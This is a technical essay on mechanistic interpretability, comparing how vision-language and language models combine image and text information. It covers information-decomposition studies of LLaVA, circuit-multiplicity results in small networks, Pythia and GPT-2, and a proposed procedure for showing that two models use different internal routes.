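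| Clarity | Fusing, true caption | Fusing, false caption | Arbitrating, true caption | Arbitrating, false caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Fusing and arbitrating models both choose the picture's answer when the image is clean, whatever the caption says, and both follow the caption when the image is useless. Xiu and colleagues measured only these two extremes, a real image and noise. The strategies differ in how the caption's effect depends on image clarity. In a fusing model, switching from a true caption to a false one lowers the log-odds of the picture's answer, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, by $2t$ at every level of clarity. In an arbitrating model, the switch has no effect above the threshold and the full effect below it.

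Experimenters would have to look at each picture separately, because if the threshold varied between pictures, averaging over hundreds of them would turn many sudden jumps into a smooth curve that resembles fusion. An arbitrating model might also shift its reliance gradually instead of switching, and the more gradual the shift, the harder it would be to distinguish from fusion. Qwen2.5-VL's tendency to report the caption for tiny CIFAR-10 pictures is compatible with both strategies, because a model using either one would follow the caption when the image is poor.

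### Do capable models converge?

One objection is that different mechanisms may be possible but become rare as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) argues that the internal representations of capable networks are becoming more alike, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. One reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Another is that all these networks learn from data about the same world. If this is right, the same answers from two strong models would be better evidence of similar internals than the same answers from two weak ones.

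Some of the results above favour this view. The sixteen image classifiers' errors were more alike than people's, and the networks that add numbers were more alike than they first seemed. But representations are only part of a mechanism. Two models could have identical hidden states that record both what the picture shows and what the caption says, while one model's next layer uses the picture information and the other's uses the caption information. Comparing the hidden states would show a perfect match, but the models would give the same answer only when the caption was true.

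The four models that Hua and colleagues tested come close to this situation. After the early layers, simple classifiers could recover both the image's label and the caption's label from every model's hidden states, yet the models' answers favored different sources. This difference showed up in how the hidden states were arranged. Hua and colleagues grouped similar last-layer states and measured whether the groups matched the requested source better than the misleading one. This measure had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy, though a close relation is expected because the last layer feeds directly into the answer. Two models can therefore hold the same information in their middle layers and still diverge near the output.

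The audio-visual study shows a similar gap within one model. On the altered clips, Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens to decode words from the audio tokens. These words scored 61.4% for capturing the actual sounds, while the model's descriptions scored 23%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first only measures whether the right sounds appear somewhere among the decoded words. But the decoded words often included the correct sounds even when the description left them out.

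Larger, stronger models could plausibly also learn to use the information in the same way when the instruction names the source to report, because then there is one right answer and training can reward it. This is less plausible when a picture and a caption conflict and the user hasn't said which to trust. The world that the models learn from doesn't settle which to trust, so two models could represent that world equally well and still choose differently.

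## Why different measurements do not always mean different mechanisms

Two groups used PID to study LLaVA-1.5-7B and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Xiu and colleagues found that by the end of training, synergy was the largest part of the information behind the model's MMBench answers. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found that at the final layer, synergy made up less than 2% of the total and information unique to language about 82%. If these results had come from two different models, the models would have seemed to use opposite strategies.

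### Two profiles of LLaVA-1.5

Wu and colleagues used six groups of questions from GQA, a benchmark of questions about real photographs. Some ask for an object's category, others for a spatial relation or a comparison of two objects. At every layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the image tokens into one vector and those of the question tokens into another. They then estimated how much information the two vectors contain about the answer.

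| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image source | Average image vector at the language model's input | Average hidden state of the image tokens at each layer |
| Text source | Average text vector at the input | Average hidden state of the question tokens at each layer |
| Target | The model's probabilities for the answer letters | The task label in the main text, the score of the correct answer in the appendix |
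| Estimator | BATCH, with predictions from two noise runs | PID Flow, which relies on correlations |
| Data | MMBench questions, answered correctly or not | At least 900 correctly answered questions per GQA task |
| Layer of the main result | Sources from the input, answer from the output | Sources from the last layer |
| Largest part | Synergy | Unique to language |

The 2% figure for synergy doesn't match Wu and colleagues' detailed results. At the last layer, synergy ranges from 2.5% of the total on questions about location to 11.1% on questions about categories, and averages 5.7%. The share unique to language ranges from 48.1% to 97.3%, so the contrast with MMBench remains large.

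### One computation with two labels

The two studies' measurements probably differ mainly because the studies mean different things by "unique to language". Suppose half of the pictures show a red car and a blue bicycle, and the other half show a blue car and a red bicycle. Half of the questions ask for the car's colour and half for the bicycle's. Neither the picture nor the question alone predicts the answer, but together they determine it.

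A model could solve this by letting the question tokens read the right colour from the image. The PID values then depend on where a researcher takes the two vectors:

| Where the vectors come from | $R$ | Unique to image | Unique to text | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input, before the question tokens have read the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A late layer, where the question tokens hold the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

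The model and its computation are the same in both rows. In the late layer, the question tokens alone are enough to determine the answer. The image tokens still aren't, because they can't attend to the question and so contain no information about which object it is about. The whole bit of information therefore counts as unique to language, even though the answer can't be determined without the image.

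Wu and colleagues count information as language-unique if only the question's tokens hold it, wherever it came from. Xiu and colleagues instead measure what the text supports when noise replaces the image. In their layer-by-layer analysis, they still use the image and text at the input as the two sources, and change only the layer from which they read the prediction.

Copying doesn't always produce this result. If every picture showed a single car and every question asked for its colour, the image tokens would still hold the answer after the question tokens had copied it, so the bit would be redundant. A category is often recognisable from the picture alone, which may be why Wu and colleagues found the most redundancy, 7.74 of 31.99 bits, on questions about categories.

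They call the process modal transduction. Information unique to the image is highest in the first layers and declines with depth, while information unique to language rises sharply from about layer 19. This fits the text-mediated path that knockouts had suggested in LLaVA. It also partly agrees with the layer-by-layer results of Xiu and colleagues, in which information unique to the text was high in the later layers but fell at the last one.

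The answer format probably adds to the contrast, because matching the picture to a list of lettered options raises synergy on MMBench.

### How PID Flow can miss synergy

In the example with the car and the bicycle, all the information is synergy at the input. Wu and colleagues report that synergy stayed under 15% of the total at every layer, including the embedding layer, where the question tokens don't yet contain information from the image. Answering their questions may require less combining of image and text than the example does, but the estimator could also have missed some synergy.

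PID Flow first compresses each average vector, keeping 95% of its variance. A normalizing flow, a neural network whose steps can be reversed, then reshapes the values so that they follow a normal distribution. For two normally distributed variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information has a simple formula:

$$I(A;B) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

If two variables are jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.9 between them corresponds to 1.2 bits of shared information. Real hidden states don't have to be Gaussian, and correlations can miss synergy completely. If we code the two kinds of picture, the two questions and the two colours as 1 and −1, the answer is the product of the picture and question values. It isn't correlated with either of them, so a method based on correlations detects no information.

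The researchers define redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts that the sources carry separately:

$$R = \min\{I(X_V;Y),\, I(X_L;Y)\}$$

This rule can't explain the low synergy. Redundancy can't exceed the smaller of the two sources' amounts of information, so the rule gives the largest possible $R$, and the consistency equations then give the largest possible $S$. The rule also makes one of the two unique parts zero, because it counts all of the smaller source's information as redundant. Yet both unique parts are positive in five of the six tasks for LLaVA-1.5, so the published values can't come from the printed rule. Applying the rule to the same amounts of information would raise average synergy from 5.7% to 12% and lower the language-unique share to 75%.

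The totals, which average 22.28 bits, are another reason for caution. A discrete answer would need about five million equally common values to carry that much information. If the target is a single number, such as the score of the correct answer, the two vectors would have to leave less than a trillionth of its variance unexplained. About 900 questions per task are too few to support such precision. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and put more trust in the ranking of the parts.

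### A knockout that should have lowered the language share

To test whether visual information moves into the question tokens, Wu and colleagues blocked the flow from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a close relative of LLaVA-1.5 that accepts larger images and had shown a very similar profile. They predicted three increases in the last layer. Information unique to the image would rise because it could not move into the question tokens, synergy would rise because the model would have to combine the sources less efficiently, and the total would rise because this compensation would take extra processing.

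The table shows the changes in per cent. The last column wasn't one of the predictions.

| Task | Unique to image | $S$ | Total | Unique to language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a relation | +18.1 | +25.9 | +8.6 | +7.7 |
| Logical questions | +7.7 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Questions about location | 0 | +25.2 | +10.0 | +9.5 |
| Comparing attributes | −86.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Choosing an attribute | +6.0 | −5.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
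| Choosing a category | +4.5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

All three predictions held in two of the six tasks. If each prediction independently had an even chance of holding, all three would hold in at least two tasks about 17% of the time. The researchers attribute the exceptions to the nature of the tasks. For example, they suggest that high redundancy gives the model other ways to get the information when it chooses a category. They said they expected this before presenting the results, but it doesn't explain the comparison task, where redundancy was low and the total still didn't rise.

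Some of the changes are also within the noise. For questions about categories, the paper gives the unblocked model's synergy as 3.30 bits in one place and 3.50 in another. This 6% difference is larger than the 3.9% fall attributed to the knockout. The 86.3% fall is large only in relative terms, from 0.08 to 0.01 bits.

The last column matters most for the conflict with Xiu and colleagues. Cutting the question's tokens off from the image changed the language-unique information by between −3.3% and +9.5%. If most of that information were image content stored at those tokens, it should have fallen sharply. Wu and colleagues attribute the increases to compensation, but without access to the image, the model could compensate at those tokens only by making better use of the question's wording.

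The definitions certainly differ, but we don't know how much of the 82% is image content. Shuffling the pictures among the questions and estimating the parts again would test this directly. Any information about the original answers that remained in the question tokens would have to come from the wording or from the estimator.

### Many explanations of one small network

The PID studies summarise thousands of hidden values in four numbers, so their results depend on how the values are summarised. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would leave only one explanation if researchers had a full account of a network's parts instead. They used networks so small that they could check almost every candidate explanation.

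One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The researchers took every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran it as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR without error. They then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the behaviour of each neuron in these circuits. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

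The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR suits this approach because several formulas compute it. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, they replaced those neurons' values with values from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried on the XOR network passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

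Two rival algorithms can both predict the effects of changes, which is a problem for any definition of a mechanism that relies on such predictions. Each algorithm had to account only for the neurons assigned to it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test should cover the whole network and require a causal reason for leaving any part out. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

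When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid circuits, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. This gives some hope that large models, which have to use the same components for many tasks, may also have fewer valid circuits for each task. However, a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

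These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm in different places, and they count a working circuit with one harmless extra neuron as another circuit. Their networks are also tiny compared with a vision-language model, and they acknowledge that the problem might not carry over. But a search that stops at the first circuit that passes its test could return two different circuits for the same network, so it could also return different circuits for two models that work in the same way.

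### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real language models, though only text-only ones. The study tested five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. If the text contains "A B C D" and later "A B C", the correct next word is "D".

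The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control set that mixed them. They drew three sets of words for each of the five conditions and searched for a circuit for each set in every model, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, starts with all connections between the model's components. It replaces the value one connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes.

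Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, compared with 38.5% for two from the same band. The gap was small in all five models, at 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but statistically reliable. Taken alone, the 36.6% figure makes the circuits look more specialised than this comparison suggests.

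To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that only one condition had. On average, the additions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band. Only 1 to 2% of the added connections reappeared in all three searches for the same condition. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

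Finding no difference is only informative if the test can detect one when it exists. The researchers therefore trained small networks to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, they first confirmed that copying and answering from memory depended on different groups of components. The same procedure then detected the difference in both structure and function.

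The results also depended on how strictly the researchers tested a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the search rejected. Keeping the rejected connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid how differently the circuits performed with only the connections the search had selected.

These results don't apply to every claim about routes. The search made one decision per connection for all token positions, but the direct and text-mediated paths differ in which tokens carry the information. Changing word frequency is also a milder change than replacing one model with another. But the results do show that low overlap between circuits is, by itself, weak evidence of different mechanisms. The low overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found between picture and text circuits is therefore less informative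 than their experiments that swapped the components.

### When the analyst's choices change the circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small, an early text-only model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale kept the model and task the same but varied the analysis, combining published options for seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to search for a circuit, disable a connection and score the result. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

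The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the model's behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread over the network. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act. The two analyses led to different statements in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement pointed to early layers and the next most common to late layers.

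The score was the choice with the greatest influence, but standardising it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. The figure fell to 27.1% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement. Random circuits of matching size disagreed more often, in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches did find something real about the model.

The circuits also behaved differently. They agreed in about 60% of cases, almost exactly the rate expected by chance (kappa = 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence that the searches are not merely sampling different versions of one mechanism.

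This seems to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, but the two studies selected circuits differently. The Pythia study used one search method and chose its settings so that the circuits performed well. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In the GPT-2 study, a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. More than half came from analyses that used comprehensiveness, a score for how much the model's performance drops without the circuit. A circuit can score well and still be unable to do the task alone.

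Circuits that do a task well must agree most of the time, because they give the same correct answers. When two circuits give different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement in 40% of cases would imply an average error rate of at least 20%. Disagreement was highest, at 48%, among the smallest circuits. Since every analysis also used the same GPT-2 weights, the low agreement may reflect incomplete circuits more than rival mechanisms.

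The two studies show that researchers can find different circuits in the same model depending on the data or the method of analysis they choose. Neither study tested images, and each covered a narrow set of tasks, so the size of the effect in a vision-language model is unknown.

### A procedure for comparing routes

These problems suggest how a researcher could support a claim that two models, such as Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, use different routes. These two models gave the same answer to the map question but had very different synergy on MMBench.

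A comparison between two models should use the same items, with identical pictures, wording and order of options, and preferably only items that both models answer the same way. Wu and colleagues found that the language-unique share varied by almost 50 percentage points between tasks within one model, while the averages for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 differed by only 1.3 points. Testing one model on categories and the other on locations would have made them look very different. Gemma and Qwen answered the same MMBench questions, but their averages include questions they answered differently.

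A comparison of two models should also use the same measurement for both, from the sources to the estimator. Xiu and colleagues did this, but they replaced the image with noise matched to the statistics of each model's own input vectors, so the two models didn't receive the same replacement. Repeating the runs with unrelated photographs instead of noise would show whether the difference between the models depends on the noise.

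The difference between the models then needs a baseline. If $d_{AB}$ is the average difference between measurements of models A and B, and $d_{AA}$ and $d_{BB}$ are the average differences between repeated measurements of each model, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = d_{AB} - \frac{d_{AA}+d_{BB}}{2}$$

In the largest Pythia model, where the comparison is between frequency bands rather than models, circuits differed by an average of 0.634 between bands and 0.615 within them, a gap of only 0.019. The difference between Gemma and Qwen looks much larger relative to its baseline. Their synergy on MMBench differs by about 0.94, more than 150 times the largest change in either model's value when Xiu and colleagues varied the pooling and the threshold. But those settings hardly affect the estimator, so the baseline should also include variation from new samples of questions, paraphrases and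 reordered options.

Connecting the measurement to the answer requires an intervention. The image-removal experiment by Xiu and colleagues is evidence that the models differ in how much they depend on the image, but not that they use different paths. To support a claim about the path, researchers would have to patch the image tokens and the question tokens of both models with states from another real picture. They should also check that the test can detect a difference in path by applying it to a pair of models trained to use different ones.

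Finally, the claim should predict something about inputs that weren't used to form it. Suppose the claim is that Gemma starts from a strong guess based on the text and Qwen doesn't. The researcher would replace the picture with an unrelated photograph and record which option each model favours, then blur the right picture until the model starts making mistakes. If the claim is right, Gemma's wrong answers should mostly be the option it favoured without the picture, while Qwen's should be spread more evenly over the other options. If both models' mistakes followed the same pattern on a few hundred new questions, the claim would be wrong, even if the gap in synergy were large.
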